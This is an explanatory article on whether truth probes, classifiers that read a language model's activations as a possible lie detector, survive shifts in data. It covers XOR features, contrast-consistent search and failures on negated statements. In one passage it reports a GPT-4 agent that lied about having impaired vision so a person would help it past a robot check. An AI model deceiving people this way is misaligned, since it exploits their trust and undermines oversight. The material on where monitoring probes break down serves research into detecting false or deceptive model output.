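# Do truth probes survive a change of data? Features that never varied in training, and what diverse training data does about them

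## What a truth probe is and how its robustness is tested

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores whether a statement is true. Researchers train it on statements they know to be true or false, without changing the language model. A reliable probe could flag false output without relying on the model's self-reports, so researchers are interested in probes as a check on factual errors and as a possible lie detector.

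Truth probes have often done well on statements that resemble their training data and much worse on others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It classified 82.3% of unseen examples from that set correctly, but only 54.4% on average across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

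### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which process these vectors in a sequence of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it consists of the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

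An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Llama 2 7B, which appears in many probing studies, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. Most truth probes read the residual stream, but some, including those of Liu and colleagues, read the output of attention heads, which move information between tokens.

Because attention carries information forward through the text, the activation at the end of a statement can reflect the whole statement. To find where this happens, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same statement about Toronto, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacements over the last word and the closing full stop had a marked effect, so they trained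 their probes on the activation at the full stop. The choice of token matters because, over the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, with statements ending in "China" forming a cluster whether they were true or false.

### Fitting a direction and a threshold

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs each labelled statement through the model and stores the activation $h$ at the chosen layer and token, with a label $y$ of 1 for true and 0 for false. A fitting procedure then finds a vector $\theta$, the truth direction, and a number $b$ that sets the threshold. The score of a statement is

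$$s(h) = \theta^{T}h + b,$$

and the probe classifies the statement as true if the score is at least zero.

Logistic regression, the most common fitting procedure, converts scores to probabilities with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and chooses the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log \sigma(\theta^{T}h_i + b) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(\theta^{T}h_i + b)\right) \right].$$

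This quantity grows when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct label. Minimising it raises the scores of true statements and lowers those of false ones.

The difference-of-means or "mass-mean" probe of Marks and Tegmark requires no optimisation. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^{+}$, and subtracts the average activation of the false ones, $\mu^{-}$:

$$\theta_{mm} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p_{mm}(h) = \sigma(\theta_{mm}^{T}h).$$

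They first centre the data on its mean, so no separate $b$ is necessary. For test data from the same source as the training data, they use $\sigma(\theta_{mm}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}h)$ instead, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. This correction tilts the decision boundary to compensate for other features that overlap with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts the boundary similarly without a separate correction.

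The two procedures classify about equally well on larger models, but they find different directions. Marks and Tegmark added each direction, learned from statements about cities, to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary in Llama 2 13B. On a scale where 1 means that the model treats the false statements as true with the same confidence as true statements, the mass-mean direction reached 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13. High accuracy therefore does not show that the model uses the direction a probe found.

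Researchers usually train a probe at several layers of the model and keep the best one. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces model knowledge back to training data, keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate development set. In a robustness test, the data used to choose the layer matters. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retests truth probes on altered statements. It chooses the layer on the original statements and keeps it for the altered ones, so the altered data cannot influence the choice.

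### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is what guessing achieves, and below 0.5 means false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

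The following invented scores, for three true and three false statements, show how the two measures can diverge.

| Test data | True statements | False statements | Accuracy at threshold 0 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 4, 3, 1 | 2, −1, −3 | 5/6 = 83% | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Every score 5 higher | 9, 8, 6 | 7, 4, 2 | 3/6 = 50% | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Direction reversed | −4, −3, −1 | −2, 1, 3 | 1/6 = 17% | 1/9 = 0.11 |
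| Little relation to truth | 4, 1, −1 | 3, 2, −3 | 3/6 = 50% | 5/9 = 0.56 |

In this example, a uniform shift in the scores and a near-total loss of signal both give 50% accuracy, but they need different remedies. After the shift, moving the threshold from 0 to 5 restores the original 83%. When the scores have little relation to truth, no threshold gets more than four of the six statements right. If the direction is reversed, flipping its sign would recover the information, but we can't tell that it needs flipping without some labels from the new data.

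A shift of this kind occurred in one of the first studies of truth probes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested their classifier on 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7B had written. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the classifier for the best layer reached 64% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76. It marked roughly 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to 71%. This fix was simple, but it required labelled sentences of the new kind.

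### True, believed, or a lie

Discussions of truth probes often conflate three things a probe might detect: whether a statement is true, whether the model takes it to be true, and whether the model is lying. "Belief" is a common shorthand for the second and need not imply anything about a mind. Lying here means trying to mislead by asserting something the model takes to be false.

These targets can easily differ. A model that imitates human text may learn and repeat a popular misconception, which is false but not a lie. A model that follows an instruction to answer a question incorrectly writes something it takes to be false, but it doesn't deceive anyone. Marks and Tegmark call this compliance and exclude it from their study. They also recount one of the clearest lies in the literature, which OpenAI documented in 2023. An agent running on GPT-4 told a person that it had impaired vision to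 get help with a test meant to keep out robots, and its private notes show that it was making up an excuse.

What a probe learns depends first on its labels. Truth probes mostly learn from labels that record whether a statement is true. On easy statements, the model's beliefs nearly always match the facts, so a high score cannot show which of the two a probe tracks. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used statements that their models were very likely to understand, and they acknowledge that their data cannot separate "true" from related properties such as "commonly believed". The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper refers to lying, but their labels record factual truth. Deception probes instead learn from the model's honest and dishonest answers, so evidence about one type of probe does not automatically apply to the other.

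### Features that correlate with the label and features that never vary

Suppose an apprentice baker is learning to tell finished loaves from underbaked ones, and every finished loaf in the lessons happens to be round and every underbaked one long. The apprentice may learn to judge by shape. Shape is a spurious feature here because it separates the labels in training but not later.

A truth probe could, for example, be detecting how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish vocabulary, truth and the probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to the statement correlate at 0.95. To see how well a probe could do using probability alone, they trained one on text unrelated to facts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This probe was accurate on the vocabulary statements but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend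 to be improbable, as with some negated statements.

The second danger can arise without a spurious correlation. Suppose the apprentice now learns to judge loaves by colour, always under the same yellow lamp. The lamp shines on good and bad loaves alike, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Under a white lamp every loaf looks paler, and the apprentice puts finished bread back in the oven. The lamp is a constant feature, so checking the training data for suspicious correlations would not reveal it.

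A constant feature can affect a linear probe in the same way. Suppose activations have two entries. A true statement contributes (1, 0), a false one contributes (−1, 0), and formal style adds (3, 3). If the training data contains no formal text, both logistic regression and the mass-mean method find the direction (1, 0) with a threshold of zero. On purely formal text, true statements have the activation (4, 3) and false ones (2, 3). Their scores, 4 and 2, are both above the threshold, so the probe classifies everything as true. Accuracy is 50%, but AUROC is still 1 because true statements score higher than false ones. If the test data mixes formal and informal text, a false formal statement (score 2) outranks a true informal one (score 1), and AUROC falls to 0.75.

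If formal statements, both true and false, are added to the training data, logistic regression moves towards the direction (1, −1), along which style cancels out, and classifies all four kinds of statement correctly. The uncorrected mass-mean direction stays at (1, 0) because style has the same average among true and false statements, so that probe still gets half of them wrong. In this toy case, more varied data fixes the errors only for a probe that can use the variation. Real activations have thousands of entries, and the example doesn't show how often such overlaps occur.

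The boundary between the two dangers is disputed. In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that failures from constant features were already familiar. He pointed to a game-playing agent that had almost always trained with monsters present and misbehaved once they were gone. The post's author replied that the cause was an ordinary correlation, since picking up shields had gone together with a high score as long as there were monsters. Shah answered that the constant-feature problem can also be described as a correlation, between truth and a derived feature such as an XOR feature, which is on when exactly one of two other features is on. The two descriptions are compatible, because a constant feature may be uncorrelated with the label and still maintain a correlation that breaks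 when the feature changes.

### Origins

The present line of research began in 2022 and 2023, on models that are now old. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that needed no labels, since human labels may be wrong or unavailable. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each question into a pair of texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, to remove the trace of the words "Yes" and "No", and then fits a linear probe whose probabilities $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ for the two texts minimise

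$$\left[p^{+} - (1-p^{-})\right]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the empty solution in which both are 0.5.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues did not test lying, but they did put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, they note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so its accuracy may have dropped because the prefix was unfamiliar, not because it was misleading.

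The CCS formula does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings for each test set, which would hide a direction that had reversed. Any feature that is fully on in one text of each pair and fully off in the other also brings the loss to zero, whether or not it relates to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) later proved that CCS does not specifically optimise for knowledge and showed in controlled experiments that it can find other features.

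Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network with three hidden layers, instead of a linear probe, on labeled sentences. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts), trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. The network's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Asking OPT-6.7B directly whether the sentences were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave an accuracy of about 54%.

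Holding out a topic was a better test than a random split, because a probe could not succeed by learning which cities belong to which countries. But most of the sentences still followed fixed patterns, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that the classifier was trained only on affirmative statements.

### What a robustness test compares

A random split of one dataset gives the training and test portions the same constant features, so it cannot detect a dependence on any of them. To test robustness, the researcher trains the probe on data where a property is constant, fixes the layer and threshold, and then measures performance on data where that property is different. Marks and Tegmark add a control, a fresh probe trained on the test set itself. If the fresh probe succeeds where the original fails, the activations still contain the information, but the original probe used the wrong direction.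 If both fail, the model may not represent the truth of such statements in those activations, in which case no choice of training data would help.

Testing a remedy is harder, because adding the changed property to the training data shows only whether a probe can learn to handle that property, and users will meet changes that nobody anticipated. A stricter test keeps some kind of variation out of training entirely, as a held-out shift. It also separates the effect of more examples from the effect of more diverse ones, since a larger dataset with the same constant features doesn't fix the problem. The questions are what a probe gets wrong when a feature that never varied in training changes, why, and whether more varied training data corrects those errors even for changes it did not include.

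## An irrelevant name before a statement: how a feature that never varied can enter the probe

Putting "Bob:" in front of every training statement may affect a truth probe, even though the name does not change whether a statement about a city is true and, because it never varies, cannot help the probe separate true statements from false ones. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, explained why in a LessWrong post in January 2024. The cause is an XOR feature, in this case one that is on when a statement is true or begins with "Bob:", but not both. Marks had run his experiment to show that language models do not represent arbitrary features of this kind, but the results suggested that they do.

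### Bananas, sheds and a disputed prediction

The experiment grew out of an argument with Rohin Shah about *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, which he had written with Sebastian Farquhar and other colleagues at Google. They tested CCS, which fits a probe to pairs of texts with opposite answers and uses no labels. In one test, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews followed by a claim that the sentiment was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% for every unsupervised method they tried. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

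Marks doubted that a linear probe could do this. CCS rewards opposite outputs for the two texts in a pair, but both texts end in the same random word, so a probe that only detects "Banana" gives both the same output. To follow the random word and still satisfy CCS, the probe has to output yes for "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" and no for the other two combinations. If we draw the four combinations as the corners of a square, the two that need a yes are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe can succeed only if the activations have a further direction along which the XOR of label and word varies.

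Shah replied that they do, and that he and his colleagues had seen this structure in visualisations they left out of the paper. He also suggested why a model might benefit from it. If two features $a$ and $b$ are coded as 1 when on and −1 when off, their product $ab$ is −1 when exactly one is on and 1 otherwise, so it carries the same information as the XOR. A model with directions for $a$, $b$ and $ab$ can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum. For example, $(1 + a + b + ab)/4$ equals 1 when both are on and 0 in the other three cases.

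Shah claimed this only for the case he had studied and guessed that the pattern would recur elsewhere. Marks objected that if the pattern were general, ordinary supervised probes should fail all the time. If $b$ is always off in the training data, $a$ and the XOR of $a$ and $b$ are identical there, so training does not favor either one, and the probe's accuracy should drop to about 50% once $b$ is on. Probes usually do better than that. Shah expected the direction of $a$ to be more prominent, which would keep the probe accurate.

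### What Marks found in Llama 2 13B

Marks used two sets of about 1,500 statements each from his earlier work, one with statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and the other with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The data then covered all eight combinations of which name came first, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 14 of Llama 2 13B, trained logistic-regression probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

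The probes could detect the XOR of the name and "not" almost perfectly. Marks chose this pair because he could think of no use the model would have for their XOR. He then centred the plain and negated statements separately, which prevents a linear probe from detecting "not" itself, but the probes could still detect the XORs involving "not". He got similar results with the name at the end of the statement, and with randomly generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

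Each of these activations has 5,120 entries, and the training portion held only about 2,400 statements, so a linear probe could have fitted almost any labelling of those statements. The evidence therefore comes from the test portion, where the XOR probes also did well.

Marks also checked the prediction that had made him sceptical. A truth probe trained only on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked fine on statements beginning with "Bob:", but a probe trained only on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones. So readable XOR features do not ruin every probe trained on data with a constant feature.

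To test whether any network of this size would have XOR features, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices. This destroys what the model has learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes on the shuffled model could still detect the name and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two was at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any XOR feature, because the rule "Alice, 'not', or both are present" agrees with the XOR in three of the four combinations. So the XOR features in the real model appear to depend on training.

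Commenters noticed that some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which pure guessing should not produce. The likely reason was the small dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If the random split puts four of the true ones and two of the false ones in the training portion, a probe may learn that "India" goes with truth, but three of the four statements left for testing are false. Marks reran the comparison on 10,000 generated texts, each followed by a likely or an unlikely next word and then by the "true"/"false" and "banana"/"shed" pairs, mainly to check that these low scores would disappear. In the rerun, the shuffled model did not reliably carry the word "true" or "false" to the next token, where Marks read the activations. One of the two features that the XOR combines was therefore barely present, so we can conclude little from the XOR's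 absence there.

Others had less success finding XORs. One commenter used an unnamed internal model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, each with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes for the name and for the sentiment each exceeded 90% accuracy, while probes for their XOR reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. That is no better than the "or" rule, though the commenter called the result preliminary. Two others discussed Pythia-70m, a model with only 70 million parameters, where XOR accuracy rose above 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. There is good evidence for the XORs in Llama 2 13B, but not for the strong claim that models represent the XOR of any two features they represent.

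### How the XOR enters the probe

A small calculation shows how a constant feature affects a probe through an XOR. Let $a$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $b$ be 1 for "Alice:" and −1 for "Bob:". Suppose the relevant part of the activation has three perpendicular components,

$$h = (\alpha a,\ \beta b,\ \gamma ab) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise in each component is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure salience, which is how much the activations vary along each feature's direction.

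In training data where every statement begins with "Bob:", $b = -1$ and so $ab = -a$. The average activation is $(\alpha, -\beta, -\gamma)$ for true statements and $(-\alpha, -\beta, \gamma)$ for false ones. Half the difference gives the direction of the difference-of-means probe:

$$\theta = (\alpha,\ 0,\ -\gamma).$$

The name drops out because it adds the same amount to both averages. The XOR remains because, in this data, it is a second copy of the label. Using both copies helps the probe average out noise as long as the name stays the same.

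On "Bob:" statements the score is $a(\alpha^2 + \gamma^2)$ plus noise. When the name changes to "Alice:", the XOR component changes sign relative to the truth, and the score becomes

$$s = a(\alpha^2 - \gamma^2) + \text{noise}.$$

The noise in the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha^2+\gamma^2}$ in both cases. Accuracy on "Alice:" statements is therefore $\Phi\!\left((\alpha^2-\gamma^2)/\sqrt{\alpha^2+\gamma^2}\right)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $\alpha = 2$, the results are as follows.

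| Salience of the XOR ($\gamma$) | Accuracy on "Bob:" (as in training) | Accuracy on "Alice:" | AUROC on "Alice:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 98.7% | 91% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99.98% | 8% | 0.02 |

As the XOR becomes more salient, the probe's accuracy rises on held-out "Bob:" statements but falls on "Alice:" statements. A researcher who compared layers using a random split of the "Bob:" data would therefore choose the layer where the probe does worst on "Alice:" statements.

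Logistic regression doesn't prevent this failure. With noise of this form, $\theta$ is the direction of the best possible classifier for the training data, so logistic regression converges to it as the data grows. Moving the threshold doesn't help either, because the ranking of true and false statements gets worse along with the accuracy. In the previous section's formal-style example, a new threshold would have been enough for purely formal text.

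Shah suggested two reasons why a probe might survive if $a$ is twice as salient as the XOR. The first was that the probe might follow $a$ alone, or nearly so, though he said he did not know whether it would. In this calculation it does not, since the XOR has half the weight of $a$. The second was that $a$ would still outweigh the reversed XOR, so most classifications would remain correct, only with less confidence. This happens in the row for $\gamma = 1$.

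The calculation also explains the banana result. Here $a$ is whether the text claims a positive sentiment, and $b$ is the random word. CCS subtracts the average of each group of texts, which removes $a$ and in effect sets $\alpha$ to zero. The XOR remains because it is positive as often as negative within each group. Shah therefore predicted that a supervised probe for $a$, trained after the same subtraction with $b$ held constant, would get nearly everything wrong once $b$ changed.

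Marks was puzzled that XORs could be almost perfectly readable while probes still generalised. The two observations are compatible if a probe's ability to read the XOR depends on $\gamma$ relative to the noise, while the damage to a truth probe depends on $\gamma$ relative to $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, a probe trained to detect the XOR would be 99.9% accurate, and the truth probe trained on "Bob:" would still classify almost every "Alice:" statement correctly. Marks's visualisations give some support to this explanation. "Not" and the name lay along the first and third principal components, which are among the directions of greatest variation in the activations, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

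### What balanced training data changes

Now let the name vary in training. Write $m_{+}$ for the average of $b$ among the true statements and $m_{-}$ for its average among the false ones. Half the difference between the class averages is then

$$\theta = \left(\alpha,\ \ \beta\,\frac{m_{+}-m_{-}}{2},\ \ \gamma\,\frac{m_{+}+m_{-}}{2}\right).$$

If every statement begins with "Bob:", both averages are −1, and the formula gives the direction $(\alpha, 0, -\gamma)$ found above. If "Alice:" begins all the true statements and "Bob:" all the false ones, the direction is $(\alpha, \beta, 0)$, and the probe has learned an ordinary spurious feature. Both unwanted terms vanish only when $m_{+} = m_{-} = 0$, which means each name begins half of the true statements and half of the false ones. The probe direction is then $(\alpha, 0, 0)$.

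Making the name unrelated to the label is not enough to remove the XOR term. If, for example, 10% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones begin with "Alice:", both averages are −0.8 and most of the term remains. The effect on accuracy depends on how the probe is fitted. The table gives accuracy on "Alice:" statements with $\alpha = \gamma = 2$, for the plain difference-of-means probe and for a linear discriminant, which is the same probe with the covariance correction described in the previous section.

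| Share of "Alice:" in training | Difference of means | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 51% | 59% |
| 10% | 62% | 90% |
| 25% | 81% | 96% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

The linear discriminant does better on unbalanced data because it gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within a class. Once both names occur among the true statements, the XOR component takes two values there, and the discriminant treats that spread as noise. At 10% its weight on the XOR shrinks from −1.6 to −0.66, compared with a weight of 2 on truth. At 0% there is no spread, so the correction has no effect. A small amount of variation can therefore greatly help a probe that accounts for covariance, while a simple difference of means needs a nearly even balance.

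However, full balance lowers accuracy on "Bob:" statements from 99.8% to 97.7%, because the probe no longer uses a second signal that worked well as long as the name never changed.

### Many features at once

Real texts differ in many ways besides the speaker's name, and XORs can combine more than two features. With ten irrelevant features $b_1, \dots, b_{10}$, there are $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ products, such as $ab_1$ or $ab_2b_5b_9$, that combine the label with at least one of them. If all ten features are constant in training, each of these products matches either the label or its opposite throughout the training data.

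The features can be varied one by one, without a separate remedy for each product. A difference-of-means probe weights the component for $ab_2b_5b_9$ in proportion to the average of $b_2b_5b_9$ over the training data. If $b_2$ is 1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, independently of the label and all the other features, the positive and negative values of $b_2b_5b_9$ cancel, whatever $b_5$ and $b_9$ do. The same happens to every product that includes at least one such feature, so only products made up entirely of constant features remain in the probe. If seven of the ten features vary in this way, $2^3 - 1 = 7$ of the 1,023 products are left.

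The features must vary independently of each other as well as of the label. If half of the statements in a dataset begin with "Alice:" and contain "not", while the other half begin with "Bob:" and don't contain it, each feature is balanced. But the product of the two is always 1, so the three-way product with truth still matches the label. Marks's full dataset avoids this by including all eight combinations of name, negation and truth. When researchers can add features at will, they can get the same effect on average by assigning each one with a separate coin toss.

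In a finite sample, coin tosses produce some correlations by chance. The average of a product over $N$ examples is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ away from zero, or 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.03 for 1,000. A single product with an average of 0.1 only reduces accuracy from 98% to 96% in the example above, but the effects of a thousand or a million products could add up.

Whether they do depends on how quickly salience falls as products get longer. Shah proposed such a decline for XORs that arise as a by-product of other computation. As a simple version, suppose that each further feature in a product multiplies its squared salience by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The truth component has squared salience $\alpha^2$, a product with one irrelevant feature has $\rho\alpha^2$, a product with two has $\rho^2\alpha^2$, and so on. Leaving out the noise, and with features independent of the label,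 the score of a test statement with features $b_j$ works out as

$$s = a\,\alpha^2 \times \operatorname*{average}_{\text{training examples}} \ \prod_j \left(1 + \rho\, b_j b'_j\right),$$

where $b'_j$ are the features of a training example. Multiplying out the brackets gives each product of features exactly once, which is why one formula covers them all. Every training example supports the correct answer to some extent. A feature on which it agrees with the test statement multiplies that support by $1+\rho$, and one on which it differs multiplies it by $1-\rho$.

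If $\rho = 1$, a single difference reduces the support to zero. The probe could then classify only statements whose exact combination of features occurred in training, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. This is the extreme case that worried Marks. With smaller values of $\rho$, the decline is gradual. For example, if three irrelevant features are all constant in training, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\rho = 1/4$, each two-way XOR is half as salient as truth. Accuracy is then 99.7% if none of the three changes at test time, 95% if one changes, 84% if two change and 73% if all three do. Marks reported a similar pattern from experience, in which probes get continuously worse as the test data moves further from the training data.

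All these figures are illustrative. They assume perpendicular components, equal noise in every direction and features with only two values. Real activations satisfy none of these conditions exactly, and $\rho$ has to be measured for a given model.

### Why a model would contain XORs, and how salient they are

We still need to know why XORs exist, because the mechanism that produces them determines how salient they are. Marks first considered chance. A deep network passes its features through many nonlinear steps, and some direction in the result might happen to track the XOR. The results from his shuffled model are evidence against this. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, tested the same idea on artificial vectors that he passed through ten random layers. The XOR was readable when the input repeated each feature many times, but not when each feature appeared once. Language models often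 store features redundantly, though Roger was unsure whether they do so as much as his test required.

A commenter called Hoagy proposed that interference between features could produce XORs. A model may compute $a$ slightly differently depending on whether $b$ is on, for instance because both features rely on some of the same attention heads, which have a limited amount of attention to distribute. Suppose the presence of $a$ adds a vector $au$ to the activation, and $b$ shifts this to $a(u + bw)$. The extra term $ab\,w$ means that a systematic distortion of $a$ by $b$ is an XOR component. Its salience is the length of $w$, so XORs of this kind should be weak as long as the distortion is small compared with the feature. Hoagy expected at least some interference even in small models, but the results from Pythia-70m give this prediction little support.

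The explanation Marks found most likely, though he was not satisfied with it, also treats XORs as a by-product. A model has good reason to represent the combination of the first name Michael and the last name Jordan. With features coded as 0 and 1, the XOR equals $a + b - 2(a \text{ and } b)$, so a probe that can read both names and their combination can also read the XOR. The model has no such obvious reason to represent the combination of a pair like "Alice" and "not", but many of its other features may correlate weakly with that combination, and a probe could add them up. Marks thought it would be somewhat surprising if this produced near-perfect accuracy.

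XORs might also be useful in themselves. Shah pointed out that combining other features with "not" could be what a model needs to register the effect of a negation. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that early layers compute many combinations because any of them might turn out to be useful to later layers. If so, the most useful XORs could be as salient as basic features, and these would be the ones most likely to mislead a probe.

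Later theoretical work has made the by-product explanation more plausible. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that handle more features than they have neurons. It proves that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes "both on" linearly readable for every pair of features at once, provided only a few features are on at any time. The readout for one pair adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If at most one of the two features is on, the sums cancel on average. If both are on, their effects reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, which leaves a difference. The XOR then follows from the formula above. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's finding,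 and they warn that a probe can therefore succeed on a concept the model never uses.

This result seems to conflict with the shuffled model, which also had essentially random weights but no readable XOR. The difference may arise because the proof requires each input feature to be nearly exact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, stresses this condition, citing a result by Hänni and colleagues that two features can each be linearly separable while no single layer makes their combination separable. The name and "not" were separable in the shuffled model, but that alone does not meet the condition. The guarantees also concern very large networks. For the version with specially constructed weights, the survey gives a width that grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For 1,000 features that power is about 5 million, before any constant factors,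 so we cannot use the theorem to predict what happens at the width of an actual language model.

A probe that can read an XOR may still rely on it less than on a basic feature. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network with 1,000 neurons to compute, for every pair of its 100 inputs, whether both were on. Three inputs were on at a time. In the solution the network learned, each neuron has one of two weights for each input, typically around 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs the neurons therefore fall into four groups, and a weighted sum of the four group outputs can produce any yes-or-no function of the pair. Reading a single input takes weights of at most 4 on a group, while reading the XOR takes weights of up to about 13. Most training procedures penalise large weights, so Newgas expects a probe to favour the basic feature. He notes that for some settings the preference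 may reverse if the penalty applies to absolute instead of squared weights.

Newgas did not train a probe with one input held constant, but we can calculate how one would behave from his simplified table of group outputs. We use a difference-of-means probe for the first input, trained while the second is off, and rescale its scores so that "off" gives 0, "on" gives 1 and the threshold is 0.5. When the second input is on, the scores become 0.48 and 1.35. The gap between them shrinks only from 1 to 0.87, so the direction still separates "on" from "off" well. But the "off" cases now lie just below the threshold, and a little noise from the other inputs would push nearly half of them over it. In this network, the shift in scores harms the probe much more than the XOR does, and a new threshold could correct that shift.

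### Can more varied data solve the problem?

Marks concluded from his experiment that a probe can find a good direction only if the training data varies in every feature that the model represents linearly. He considered this a new kind of obstacle. Researchers can think of a feature such as "true according to Alice" and collect data that separates it from truth, but Marks saw no practical way to do the same for arbitrary Boolean functions, which combine features with "and", "or" and "not". Their number grows exponentially, and he thought researchers would mostly have to hope that they are not salient.

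Shah agreed that probes would fail far more often if XORs were as salient as basic features, and concluded from the fact that they don't that the strong version is false. He regarded the problem as ordinary spurious correlation, but he and Marks nearly agreed on the practical question. Marks wrote that he probably did not need to worry about XORs in most cases, though this might depend on the details of the setting.

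The calculation for several features partly resolves Marks's concern about data. A researcher doesn't have to list the Boolean functions, because independent and balanced variation in the basic features removes every product that contains one of them. It is still difficult to know which basic features exist. A feature that nobody thought to vary stays in the probe, along with every XOR made up only of such features. Some features are also hard to vary independently. A researcher can put a random name in front of any statement, but changing the subject or language usually alters much else about the text.

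XORs also create shortcuts that are harder to spot than single words. In the film-review data, the claim that a review is positive tends to be correct if the review contains "great". A linear probe that can read the XOR of "great" and "positive", which is whether exactly one of the two words appears, may therefore look as if it detects true claims when it only compares words. Marks suspected that this was why CCS had worked on small models that he doubted could follow the prompts. The remedy is again to vary the words independently of the truth, which is difficult when the words themselves make the claim true.

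Only testing can show how much this matters for a particular truth probe. In Marks's own data, changing the name did little harm. The word "not" caused more trouble, but unlike a name, it changes what the statement claims.

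## Negated statements: a probe trained without the word "not"

Inserting "not" into a simple factual statement makes a true statement false and a false one true. A probe that detects truth should therefore reverse its output when the word appears. Probes trained only on affirmative statements, which contain no negation, have often failed this test, and some rank false negated statements above true ones. Most probes in this section were trained on labels for factual truth and tested on factual statements. Two tests concern false answers that a model gives while playing a role.

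### Worse than guessing

Levinstein and Herrmann first reported the failure in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, a small neural network, for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with 60 layers. They trained it on six sets of statements that contained few negations, then tested it separately on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and negated statements about companies. In a second experiment, they also trained it on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements from the other topic.

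| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| The same, after adding negated company statements | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, affirmative | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| The same, after adding negated scientific facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

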